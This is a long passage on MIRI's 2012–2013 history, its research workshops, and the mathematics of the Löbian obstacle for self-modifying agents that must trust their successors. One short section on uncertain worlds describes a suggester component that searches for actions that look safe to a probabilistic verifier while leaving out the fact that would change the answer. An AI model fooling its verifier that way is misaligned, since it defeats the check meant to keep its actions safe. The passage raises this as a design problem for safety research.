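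According to Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano arrived with an idea for a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. All four then spent the week proving that one version after another either could not work or would be no use to a self-modifying AI. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found a version that seemed like it might work. They thought the result was worth one to three papers.

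The result did not solve the problem the group had started with. They had shown that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, but not how to compute one or how a machine would use it to approve a successor. Yudkowsky thought that without the original problem in mind, the work would have ended as another batch of proofs that something is impossible. The four kept going because they felt that a rational machine ought to be able to reason about itself somehow. Yudkowsky hoped their experience would show mathematicians that Friendly AI was a productive source of mathematics. One week's work was limited evidence for that, but its success gave the staff the idea of holding a series of workshops.

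### The Summit, the training program and the name

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit. It also acquired the Institute's brand and web domain, singularity.org. Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, taught business and government leaders about new technology from a campus at a NASA research park. The Institute agreed to help produce some of the later Summits and put most of the money from the sale into a separate fund for a future "Friendly AI team". Muehlhauser said in the announcement that he was looking to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

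The Institute had by then also handed its teaching of clear thinking to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), now a separate organization that raised its own funds. Karnofsky had complained in May about the staff's many side projects, and the Institute had now given up two of them, though it kept a role in producing the Summit. Muehlhauser told supporters that the Institute could declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He meant that years of outreach had produced a community large enough to contain qualified researchers, whom the Institute could hire if it had the money. That winter's fundraising drive brought in $230,000, including matching gifts. Anissimov, the media director, left in January because of the sale and the change in direction, according to MIRI's *March Newsletter*.

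The sale meant that the Institute needed a new name, because two organizations called "Singularity" were easy to confuse. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI presented the name's generality as an advantage. In its market research, researchers had said that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan", and had warned that a name should be general because an organization's work can change. The staff cited the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study as examples of general names. They said the new name suited their shift towards technical research, and that the mission had not changed.

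The buyer forced the Institute to drop its old name. The staff chose the new name with future recruits in mind, because a mathematician could put it on a CV without appearing to endorse a prediction about the future.

### Three kinds of research

MIRI (2013) explained its new priorities in a strategy published that April, after taking advice from more than 20 outsiders and spending dozens of hours on planning. It decided to do much less public outreach, because the staff were unsure that further outreach would achieve much and more prestigious groups at Oxford and Cambridge were taking it up. It also decided to concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

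To explain this choice, the staff divided their research into three kinds. *Expository research* organizes and explains existing arguments, as Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter does. *Strategic research* examines how AI will develop and what people could do about it, as Armstrong and Sotala's study of predictions does. *Friendly AI research* examines how to build an AI that can keep improving itself without losing humane values.

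The staff decided to invest little in new expository papers in 2013. They thought they had written enough for the time being, and a survey by Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy and a book by Bostrom were on the way. They said the existing papers had been highly useful, although few people had found them in journals or books. Thousands of people had read them on the Institute's website, and the staff sent them to dozens of contacts every month. This supports one of Muehlhauser's 2011 objections to journals, that papers put on the web seemed to do more good, though peer review may have made these papers better or more respectable.

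The staff valued strategic research more highly but found it hard to spend money on. Few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers could not easily catch up because most of the existing analysis had not been written down clearly. Shulman would spend nearly all of 2013 on strategic research, and Yudkowsky had spent most of the first three months of the year on his paper about the intelligence explosion. Most of the research budget would go to Friendly AI.

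### From philosophy to mathematics

The staff split Friendly AI research again, into philosophy problems and mathematics problems. Nobody yet knows how to state the philosophy problems clearly. One example is how to work out what people would value if they knew more. The mathematics problems can be stated exactly, like the obstacle the November group had worked on. The Institute hoped to eventually turn all the philosophy problems into mathematics problems. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) adds a further stage, in which researchers develop the mathematics into engineering problems.

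The April strategy gives several precedents. In 1948 Claude Shannon gave "information" an exact meaning. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did something similar for rational choice, Ray Solomonoff for learning from experience, and Andrey Kolmogorov for simplicity. Kolmogorov counted a string of digits as simple if a short computer program can print it. A million zeros are therefore simple, but a million random digits are not, because the program would have to contain nearly all of them.

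These examples show that vague ideas can sometimes be made exact, but they are all successes. To judge the Institute's chances, one would also need to know how many philosophical questions people have tried and failed to make exact. An exact definition can also leave out part of the original idea. Shannon deliberately ignored what a message means, which did no harm because telephone engineers only had to deliver the message. A definition of human values that left something out could be fatal, by the Institute's own argument.

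The staff gave three reasons for putting mathematics first. First, the Institute had an advantage in Friendly AI, because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop its technical side. Second, good mathematical work was easier to pay for than good philosophy or strategy. Third, mathematics could attract academic attention more easily. Other researchers may reject the assumptions behind a paper on AI strategy, but any mathematician with the right background can quickly understand a precisely stated problem and may enjoy working on it without believing that it matters to society. As evidence, the staff reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft of the November result within hours after it appeared on the Institute's blog, and that several other professional mathematicians had also commented.

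All three reasons concern what the Institute could get done, and none shows that the problems it could state exactly were the most important. Yudkowsky had told Karnofsky the year before that most of the work lay in choosing the right thing to prove, and much of that work is philosophy in the sense used here. The Institute was starting with the part it knew how to begin, which was reasonable if the mathematics would help with the rest. The staff did not argue in the strategy that it would.

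### How the workshops ran

The staff preferred workshops to hiring because workshops were a cheap way to find out which people and problems were promising. They expected most of the year's workshops to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each. Three of the four workshops after April's had more than eight participants, so they may have cost more.

Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems it would address, and some visitors came only for the first day. In April the staff tried the opposite of the November experiment, bringing in 12 people to work on as many problems as possible over three weeks, though only five could stay the whole time. The later workshops lasted a week and had narrower subjects. The table draws on MIRI's *Research Workshops* and the research part of its *2013 in Review*, which Muehlhauser wrote.

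| Dates in 2013 | Place | Length | Participants | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–24 April | Berkeley | 3 weeks | 12 | Many open problems at once | Progress on probabilistic truth, cooperation between programs, and machines that trust their successors |
| 8–14 July | Berkeley | 1 week | 8 | Self-trust; probabilities for unproved mathematical statements | A proof that a machine that learns simple general truths from examples can end up giving some more complex truths a probability of zero |
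| 7–13 September | Berkeley | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory | New test problems, and some progress on making an existing theory exact |
| 23–29 November | Oxford | 1 week | 11 | Machines that reason about themselves; probabilities for unproved statements | Work that fed into the December workshop |
| 14–20 December | Berkeley | 1 week | 13 | The same | Seven technical reports |

Muehlhauser thought the July group had made less progress per day than the April one.

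The Institute also wrote up problems for people who could not attend. The first research task in the 2011 plan had been to clarify the open problems, and by the end of 2013 the Institute and its collaborators had described four of them in writing. The paper on machines that trust their successors took about two months of researchers' time. The staff then tried a less time-consuming method. Yudkowsky explained a problem to a Facebook group, then the writer Robby Bensinger and others turned his explanation into clearer posts on LessWrong.

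### Who came

Thirty-five researchers filled the 55 places at the five workshops. Fourteen of them came more than once, and only Yudkowsky attended all five. Another seven people visited for the first day of a workshop. Fifteen of the 35 had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Three were faculty members at the level of assistant professor or above, and most of the others were graduate students, postdoctoral researchers or people working independently. Three of the 35 were women. Muehlhauser described the participants as very bright but almost all under 30, with few publications, and he wanted to attract more experienced people.

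In June 2013 the Institute put an application form on its website. By the end of the year it had received 227 applications, not counting spam and applications from people plainly unable to do mathematical research. The staff had judged 60 applicants promising and were still considering 47. Twenty-three of the 60 attended a workshop that year, and about half of those 23 had previously had little or no contact with the staff.

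In March the Institute published a list of courses and textbooks for anyone who wanted to work on its problems. Nate Soares, who worked at Google, studied several of the books, attended the December workshop and wrote one of its reports. Muehlhauser said that Soares could not have taken part without studying first.

At the end of 2013 the Institute had five full-time staff, and only Yudkowsky did research. The other four ran the organization, and Muehlhauser defended this division of work as a way to free researchers from administration. He expected to hire two of the year's workshop participants in the first half of 2014. Until then, the Institute's mathematics depended largely on people who had other employers or worked for themselves.

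Muehlhauser had the impression that the Institute had produced about as much public research on Friendly AI in 2013 as in 2000 to 2012 combined. The earlier research was easy to match because it consisted of only a few non-technical essays, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. He added, though readers could not check it, that if unpublished work was counted, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those earlier years than the Institute and all its workshops made in 2013.

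### Seven reports in December

Results from the earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear, even as drafts. In December the participants wrote up their results during the workshop and in the days after it. Fallenstein (2013) admitted in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* that the write-ups were quick and somewhat rough. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists three reports by Fallenstein, a mathematician who had become a research associate a year earlier, and one each by Jeremy Hahn, Soares, Nisan Stiennon and Yudkowsky.

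Readers began criticizing the reports immediately. Hahn's report was about Abram Demski's method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. If a machine learns that 90% of the statements on a very long list are true, it should give any one of them a probability of about 90%. Hahn argued that Demski's method would give about 50%.

In the comments on *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, one reader objected that Hahn had applied the new information wrongly, because if exactly one of three similar statements is true, each should get a probability of one third. Hahn conceded that the report might well contain a mistake, since it had been written in a rush, and then gave an example where the problem would be real. In it, the method first settles statement A by a coin toss, then tosses a coin to settle whether exactly one of A, B and C is true, and only then picks truth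 values for B and C that fit. Among the cases where exactly one is true, A is true half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, so the order in which the method considers the statements changes their probabilities. Another reader found this clarifying but was still not sure how much it mattered.

Another reader noticed that a proof in Yudkowsky's report relied on an assumption he had not stated, and Fallenstein agreed. In March, a reader had similarly pointed out that the main theorem in the draft from the first workshop was trivial as worded. The proof established a stronger statement than the one written, and someone replied that everyone else seemed to have missed the mistake.

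These exchanges gave the Institute the kind of feedback loop Karnofsky had asked for in 2011. Strangers could point out a wrong step, and the Institute's researchers could see the error for themselves. But the loop covered only the mathematics. In the operations part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013), Muehlhauser wrote that the staff had not yet found numbers that were a decent measure of what they cared about.

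### Does a mathematician's interest say anything about AI?

The Institute cited Gowers's comment as a sign that exact problems attract attention, not as support for its warnings about AI. One LessWrong commenter went further, and wrote that they still had little confidence in the Institute's mission but much more than a few days before. The commenter was pleased that Gowers and the mathematical physicist John Baez were taking an interest, and reasoned that the Institute could evidently produce solid mathematics, which would attract more talented mathematicians. Another commenter had never expected the Institute to produce anything scientifically notable. A third found the result interesting but could not see its relevance to making AI safe.

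Logicians would want to know about a way around a classic limit on formal systems whether or not advanced AI is dangerous. The Institute's strategy relied on this, since it wanted problems that people could enjoy without sharing its beliefs. But because logicians would be interested either way, their interest is not evidence for those beliefs.

The staff had listed some of the assumptions that made it hard to win acceptance for their strategic papers, including the fragility of human values, which Goertzel had disputed, and the claim that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. On the latter point, Karnofsky had doubted that intelligence and Friendliness would stay separate in practice. The move to mathematics did not settle either dispute, but a mathematician could ignore both while working on the Institute's problems, so the Institute could recruit people without first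 winning those arguments.

The workshops would have given stronger evidence of danger from AI if mathematicians had started out doubtful and become worried after studying the problems. The Institute could have asked participants about the danger before and after each workshop. Muehlhauser reported a survey result on how happy first-time participants were to have come, with a median of 8.5 out of 10. Even a change of mind would have been only modest evidence, because people who choose to attend such a workshop are not typical mathematicians, and being skilled in logic does not qualify someone to judge when AI will arrive or how fast it will improve.

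The interest of specialists is more informative about the Institute's competence. The November result was the first sign that a group gathered by the Institute could produce mathematics that leading researchers found worth discussing. But the central idea came from Christiano, who was not on the staff, so Karnofsky could learn little from it about Yudkowsky's ability. The result was better evidence that the Institute could state a problem well enough for a talented outsider to want to solve it, which is a useful skill for an organization with one full-time researcher.

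A comment on a draft takes a few minutes, so it is also weak evidence that anyone will do the work. Baez and Nik Weaver were better examples. Baez wrote about the draft in March and took part in the December workshop. Weaver, whom Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed in *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, was a professor at Washington University in St. Louis who had helped to solve the Kadison–Singer problem, a famous question in mathematics. He had written a paper in response to the Institute's work on machines that trust their successors, and he gave a tutorial on it on the first day of the December workshop. He already worked on the foundations of mathematics and could approach the problem from there. The Institute had expected its strategy to produce this result, but such cases were rare, and Muehlhauser admitted that the workshops had led to less independent work than he had hoped.

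Donors were easier to impress. MIRI (2013) appealed for money that December, with Thiel matching gifts up to $250,000 in total, and reached its goal about three weeks early. One donor, who had just sent $10,000, was happier with the organization than ever and thought the workshops were producing "fantastic results", such as the paper on probabilistic logic. Another commenter said the Institute had become far more professional. People who gave such sums had mostly accepted the argument about AI already and wanted to know whether the Institute could do serious research. Kruel had asked for reasons to believe the argument itself, and the workshops gave him no new ones.

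## The Löbian obstacle: can a reasoning machine trust its successor?

The group that met in November 2012 had started by asking whether a machine that rewrites itself, and checks every action by mathematical proof, can prove that a cleverer version of itself will be safe to switch on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the problem in a draft of about 20,000 words, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Yudkowsky announced the draft on LessWrong in June 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A *tiling agent* is one that will approve building a successor with the same goals and kind of reasoning as itself, so that the pattern repeats like the tiles on a floor.

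### A machine that acts only on proof

A machine that looks after a greenhouse in winter can illustrate the problem, though the example does not come from the draft. Its goal is that the greenhouse never freezes, and before acting, it must prove that the action is safe, meaning that it will not let the greenhouse freeze. The machine writes its proofs in a *formal system*, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can also express statements about what a program will do and what a formal system can prove. A real machine would need further axioms about vents and heaters, but these would not affect the argument.

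Building a successor is an action, so the machine needs a proof that building one is safe. Suppose the successor is cleverer but follows the same rule, acting only when it finds a safety proof in the same formal system. If the first machine could predict everything the successor would do and prove each action safe, it would gain little by building it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required the machine to approve its successor without predicting its exact actions. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had found that he could not write convincingly about characters much cleverer than himself.

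The machine has to reason about the successor's actions in general. By reading the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will take an action only if the formal system proves the action safe. To prove that every such action really is safe, it also needs the system's *soundness*, the property that whatever the system proves is true. The machine cannot prove soundness, even though it relies on the system every time it acts.

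### Löb's theorem

The reason is *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system proves that a particular statement is true provided it is provable in that system, then the system also proves the statement itself. The theorem holds for PA and for any stronger system of the usual kind.

To see why, take any statement P and suppose the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true". Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P is true". The system can then prove P as follows.

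1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P is true" is provable as well, because the two are equivalent.
2. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof.
3. Together, these two steps give a proof of P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
4. By the starting assumption, if P is provable, it is true. So if L is provable, P is true.
5. The last sentence is equivalent to L itself, so the system has now proved L.
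6. The system can therefore prove that L is provable, and by step 4, P follows.

Now suppose the greenhouse machine could prove that its system is sound. It could then prove, for example, "if the system proves that opening every vent in January is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it could also prove that opening every vent in January is safe. It could prove any other statement the same way, including 0 = 1. A system that proves everything is useless as a guide to action. The *Löbian obstacle* is the resulting difficulty that an agent relying on proof cannot fully trust a successor that uses the same formal system.

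The difficulty arises even if the second machine only proves theorems. Nik Weaver, the mathematician who gave a tutorial at the December 2013 workshop, described such a case that month in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver 2013). A machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved a certain action safe. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly, but it still cannot act on the report. It has to check the proof line by line, although it already knows what the check will show. A machine working alone can also get stuck if it finds a short proof that a very long safety proof exists but has no time to write out the long one.

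The problem extends beyond arithmetic. Researchers in philosophy, game theory and computer science use special logics to describe what an agent knows and believes. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard ones become inconsistent if the agent can form self-referring sentences like L, and proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

### Three generations of machines

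A formal system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Suppose PA₁ is PA with the added axioms that whatever PA proves is true, and PA₂ is PA₁ with the added axioms that whatever PA₁ proves is true. Löb's theorem allows this because neither system proves its own soundness. Three generations of greenhouse machines could then use PA₂, PA₁ and PA, in that order.

| Machine | Formal system | Strongest of the three systems it can prove sound |
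|---|---|---|
| First | PA₂ | PA₁ |
| Second | PA₁ | PA |
| Third | PA | None |

The first machine proves that the second will act only on safety proofs in PA₁. It can also prove that whatever PA₁ proves is true, so it concludes that all the second machine's actions will be safe and switches it on. The second machine approves the third in the same way. The third can still look after the greenhouse, but it cannot approve a fourth machine that uses PA. It could approve only a machine that used a fragment of PA, and that machine could approve only one that used a smaller fragment.

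Starting with a stronger system only delays the problem. A machine that uses PA₁₀₀ can have a hundred generations of successors before they are down to PA. A machine whose system contains PA₁, PA₂, PA₃ and so on without end still has to pick one of these for its successor, and even if it picks PA₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, the number then falls with each generation. Mathematicians can extend the list past infinity with ordinal numbers, but any decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

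Each generation would also be worse at mathematics than the one before, so a machine meant to improve itself would instead build a less able successor each time. The hydra game is an example. A player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones lower down, and the player always wins eventually, whatever order the heads are cut in. PA can prove this for hydras of any given height, but PA₁ can prove it for all heights at once, which PA cannot.

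### An endless sequence of systems

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two ways around the obstacle. One replaces the countdown with an endless sequence of systems. The first machine uses T₀, its successor uses T₁, and so on. Each system includes PA and axioms stating that whatever the next system proves is true.

The obvious version of this fails. The systems differ only in their indices, so T₀ can prove that raising every index in a T₀ proof by one gives a T₁ proof. Since T₀ also proves that T₁ is sound, it proves its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem it then proves every statement.

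To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made the trust conditional. System number *n* trusts the next system only if *n* is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. A machine can check this for its own number by calculation. But T₀ could show that all its proofs carry over to T₁ only by proving that no number encodes such a contradiction. That would amount to proving that ZF is consistent, which T₀ cannot do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that T₀ is consistent as long as ZF is. Every machine in the sequence can trust PA.

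However, T₀ proves that ZF contains a contradiction, which is almost certainly false. Mathematicians have used ZF for about a century without finding one. The proof runs as follows. If the condition held for every number, T₀ would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. The condition must then fail for some number, which means that ZF contains a contradiction. A machine that reasoned in T₀ would still trust its successors, but it would hold a mistaken belief about the foundations of mathematics, and nobody could be sure that the mistake wouldn't affect its other reasoning.

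In one of the December reports, Yudkowsky described what he called the procrastination paradox, which helps explain why some such cost is hard to avoid. Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button eventually. Each machine can press it or leave it to its successor, and leaves it if it can prove that someone will press it later. The first machine reasons that its successor will either press the button or prove that a later machine will. Because it trusts its successor's proofs, it concludes that someone will press the button in either case, and leaves it alone. Every later machine reasons the same way, so none presses it. They have all proved a falsehood, so an endless sequence of systems cannot be sound if each fully trusts the next one's proofs.

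The greenhouse is easier, because its goal is that something never happens. Another of the December reports, by Fallenstein, describes an endless sequence of sound systems, each of which proves the next one consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Trusting a system to be consistent is weaker than trusting it to be sound, but it is enough for claims that something never happens, if a calculation would expose any exception. If the next system proved such a claim and the claim were false, it could also prove the exception by calculation, and would contradict itself. So a machine that can prove the next system consistent can accept that system's proof that the greenhouse will never freeze, but not its proof that someone will eventually press the button.

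### A number the machine does not know

Fallenstein also contributed the draft's second way around the obstacle, *parametric polymorphism*, in which every generation uses the same formal system. The system is PA with an extra symbol, κ, that stands for some whole number whose value the axioms don't specify. Under one new group of axioms, if κ is greater than zero, then whatever the system proves is true when κ is replaced by κ − 1.

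The machines also change their rule for acting. Each must now prove that the greenhouse will not freeze during the next κ steps, instead of proving that it will never freeze. Suppose the first machine is considering a successor that uses the same system and the same rule. It knows that the successor will act only on proofs of safety for κ steps, and the new axioms let it conclude that the successor's actions will be safe for κ − 1 steps. The handover takes one more step, which the first machine can check for itself. Together these make κ steps, so the first machine has met its own rule and can switch the successor on. If κ is zero, the rule covers no steps, so there is nothing to check. The second machine can approve a third in the same way, and no machine needs a weaker system than the one before it.

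Induction on κ shows that the new axioms cause no contradiction. If κ is 0, they have no effect and the system is as sound as PA, so everything the system proves is true when κ is 0. When κ is 1, the new axioms amount to exactly this claim, so they are true, and so is everything that follows from them. The same step leads from 1 to 2, and so on to any number.

Someone outside the system can follow this argument and conclude that the greenhouse is safe for any given number of steps, but the machine itself cannot. Its goal is safety for an unspecified number of steps, and it has no explanation of what that number measures or why it should have that goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented both systems as technical demonstrations that the obstacle is not absolute, rather than as realistic ways for a machine to think. They said in their abstract that they had only partly addressed "the underlying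 puzzles of rational coherence".

Weaver called the two constructions clever but thought they had a "nonstandard flavor". He suspected this was unavoidable unless someone fundamentally changed the problem.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had also asked whether a system could be built so that whenever it proves "every case of this statement is provable", it also proves "every case is true". The Institute had hoped for such a system, but within about six months of the draft's release, Weaver, an outside mathematician, showed in one paragraph that no consistent system containing PA can do this. His proof uses the statement that a given number does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. If the number does not encode one, a simple calculation proves the statement. If it does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including this statement. So the system can prove that every case is provable. If it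 could then prove that every case is true, it would prove its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 to be impossible.

### Is it enough to require a proof each time?

A natural objection is that the first machine may not need to prove that every later action will be safe. It could check only that its successor will require a safety proof for every action, including every further rewrite, and then switch it on. People who trust Peano arithmetic (PA) can see that every action in the chain will then be safe.

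This amounts to giving the machine a different rule, whose wording matters a great deal. Suppose an action counts as acceptable if it is safe or if the system proves it acceptable. This definition seems to let the machine rely on proofs at any depth, but it also guarantees that if the system proves an action acceptable, the action is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves every action acceptable, so the greenhouse machine is allowed to open the vents.

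In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor found a wording that works in a simple case. The problem comes from an earlier LessWrong discussion. Someone either offers a program chocolate or asks whether it accepts another program as its successor. The designer wants the program, and every program that comes after it, to accept the chocolate. Payor counts a program as good if it accepts the chocolate and if every successor it would accept can be proved good in the same sense. The program accepts a successor whenever it finds such a proof.

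The program accepts an exact copy of itself. The copy accepts the chocolate, and its selection rule allows only successors that come with a proof of goodness. So the copy is good, and the proof is easy to find. The failed rule let a proof substitute for safety, whereas Payor's rule requires the chocolate at every stage as well as a proof.

The objection is therefore partly right. For this task, a machine can approve its successor by proving that safety proofs will exist later, without proving now that everything will be safe. But Payor, who said that another LessWrong user had proposed the idea 13 years earlier, described the method as brittle. The program rejects some successors it should accept, such as one that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists. It still cannot conclude that all its descendants will accept the chocolate. People can conclude this because they assume that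 the program's proofs are correct, which the program itself cannot prove.

Weaver had taken a similar approach more generally in 2013. The simplest fix for the assistant that only proves theorems is to let it act whenever it proves that a safety proof exists, but he pointed out that this leaves gaps. The machine might prove "either this action is safe, or it is provably safe" without being able to prove either half. The rule would then not let it act, although the action should be allowed in either case. Weaver added a new term, "assertible", for statements that can be asserted with perfect rational justification. His system proves that everything it proves is assertible, and the machine may act on any assertible safety claim. But the system cannot in general conclude that an assertible statement is true, and without that step the argument of Löb's theorem fails.

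This deals with assistants that only think. Weaver suggested that a cautious designer might stop there and let the successor prove theorems but not act. For successors that do act, his solution needs an endless series of unspecified numbers, each smaller than the last. Ordinary whole numbers cannot go down forever, so his version is strange in the same sort of way as Fallenstein's κ.

### Uncertain worlds and limited computers

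The results so far assume that the machine reasons with certainty. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their results to environments that follow fixed rules but that the machine does not fully know. For environments that involve chance, they had only what they called a "very crude" extension. The main question of how a machine that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself remained open.

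New information can lower a probability, but it cannot invalidate a proof. A machine that is 99% sure an action is safe may learn one more fact and drop to 1%. This matters for a common way of making a clever program safe, which is to let one part suggest actions and have a simpler, trusted part verify them. If the verifier demands a proof, the suggester's cunning does not matter, because a valid proof is valid whoever found it. If the verifier demands only a high probability, the suggester can search for actions that look safe on the evidence the verifier has, and leave out the fact that would change the answer. Yudkowsky said in the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that separating the two parts does not work for machines that weigh probabilities, and he thought it was progress to be able to say exactly why.

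The draft also does not resolve what a machine with limited computing power should aim for. Such a machine cannot find the best action because there are too many to compare. It could accept any action that is good enough, but then it might approve a successor much worse than itself as long as the successor met the same standard.

A third possibility comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2003 described a self-improving machine based on proof. His *Gödel machine* runs an initial program while a second part searches through possible proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, code, surroundings and goal. If the search finds a proof that switching to a new program will bring a higher expected score than carrying on, the machine switches at once. Carrying on includes continuing to search, so the machine does not make a small improvement if waiting has a higher expected score. It can replace any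 part of its code in this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

Yudkowsky thought Schmidhuber's rule for switching was underspecified. One difficulty is that it compares the new program with carrying on as before, so what the machine will accept depends on the program it started with. The rule also leaves the Löbian obstacle in place. A Gödel machine can approve a rewrite if it can work out in detail what the new code will do. But in the rewrites that matter most, the new code will choose later rewrites by proof, and the machine has to show that those choices will be good without knowing what they are. Schmidhuber's rule doesn't give it a way to prove this, because it would first have to trust the new code's proofs.

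### Would a real AI have this problem?

One way to avoid the problem is to prevent a machine from rewriting the part of itself that makes decisions. A commenter on the announcement suggested a machine with a fixed method of thinking, a fixed goal and beliefs that could change. The restriction would protect the machine from its own mistakes. For example, if it came to believe that it should overwrite its beliefs with the digits of pi, it would be unable to do so. The commenter admitted that the same restriction might stop it from becoming very clever.

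Another commenter replied that what matters is whether a machine can reason about its own future, which even a machine with fixed code may need to do. When it is deciding whether to gather more information, it should be able to expect that the evidence will change its mind and lead to better decisions, and for that it has to trust its later judgment. Its designers could give it a rule that information is good, but it would have no way to check or improve that rule. This is a good argument that the question of self-trust is more general than the greenhouse example suggests, though it does not show that the question has to take the form Löb's theorem gives it.

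Yudkowsky accepted that the machines in the draft are "very far off" from how a realistic AI would work. He wanted something like proof because a small chance of a fatal error in each rewrite adds up over many rewrites, though he expected such proof to be useful only for some kinds of rewrite at some stages of development. His main defense was a comparison with chess. Knowing how to play perfect chess on an infinitely fast computer is far from enough to build Deep Blue, but anyone who can't explain even that doesn't understand the rules of chess or what it takes to compute a move, and has no hope of building a real chess program. Likewise, he thought, anyone who could not solve the problem for idealized machines was not ready to solve it for real ones.

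The chess comparison supports working on simplified problems, but only if this simplification is the right one. In chess, an infinitely fast computer and a real one play the same game. Engineers have since built the most capable AI systems by training neural networks, which do not choose their actions by proving theorems. Yudkowsky conceded that he could not be certain the comparison held, and that whoever built an AI might resolve the obstacle along the way.

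### Agents that use probabilities

Before the draft came out, Stuart Armstrong had noticed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to reasoning with probabilities. This suggests that a machine might escape the obstacle if it never demands complete certainty. But escaping the obstacle would not guarantee that the machine keeps its goals, and Armstrong did not prove that it would. Abram Demski, who later worked on tiling at MIRI, came to prefer probabilities to the proof-based approach. When he advertised for collaborators on the problem, he knew of nobody else still working on it.

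In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved some first results about agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had proposed on LessWrong in 2009. Such an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation.

A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows why this helps with tiling. Someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $100, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. An agent that pays gains $45 on average, so before the toss any agent would want to be one that pays. But after seeing heads, an ordinary agent has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. Given the chance before the toss, it would have rewritten itself to pay. An updateless agent pays anyway, so it has no reason to rewrite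 itself.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. Demski and colleagues proved that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its reward depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same behavior without it, so the two are equally valuable. They found this result unsatisfying because an agent that has made all its decisions in advance never has to trust a later self. Deciding everything in advance also violates the Vingean principle, because no powerful agent could work out everything in one calculation.

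In a more realistic version of the theory, the agent chooses one response at a time, but it can then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and wipes its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too and get $5 instead of $10, so it would gain by rewriting itself.

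Demski and colleagues had to assume that the agent does not face traps of this kind. They also limited each self-modification to changing one later response, and did not let it trigger further modifications. Their main argument is that changing a later response is worth the same as only pretending to change it and then giving that response anyway. This cannot be worth more than the best available combination of an action now and a response later. The agent expects its later self to do at least as well as the response in that combination, so it expects to do at least as well if it does not modify itself as if it does.

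This agent has to expect that its later self will choose well, whereas the agents in the 2013 draft prove that their later selves are right. Demski and colleagues admitted that this is close to assuming the answer, because the agent must know, or overestimate, how good its best future action will be before it knows which action that is. They compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The agent also has to hold exact expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's group had described a way to do something like that consistently, but no computer could carry it out.

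Even with these assumptions, the theorem shows only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. It might be indifferent, in which case it could still change itself by accident or because someone asked it to. Demski and colleagues called their theorems sketches, a long way from giving practical advice.

They hoped to do better with logical induction, a method MIRI researchers published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. An agent that used it would not need to know all the consequences of its beliefs. But its early beliefs could be almost anything, and an updateless agent relies on those beliefs to decide what it would have committed to. Demski and colleagues suggested that the agent should act on what it learned later unless it had a good reason not to, but they did not yet know how to define this precisely.

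An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption that the agent knows how good its future actions will be. The agent may misjudge its later choices, but an error of a given size makes self-modification look better by at most that amount. If the agent keeps learning from the rewards it receives, its average error over time shrinks towards zero, and so does its average preference for self-modification. In one version, this requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, though it never has to rewrite itself irreversibly.

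That is a more believable picture of a learning machine than one that is right from the start. But an average can shrink to zero while the agent still occasionally makes a serious mistake, as long as the mistakes become rarer. In 2013 the Institute was concerned about a machine that might make one fatal change to itself and have no chance to learn from it. The follow-up also keeps the rule that each self-modification changes only one response, so it does not cover a machine that replaces its whole way of thinking.

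## Two other workshop results: probabilistic truth and cooperation between programs

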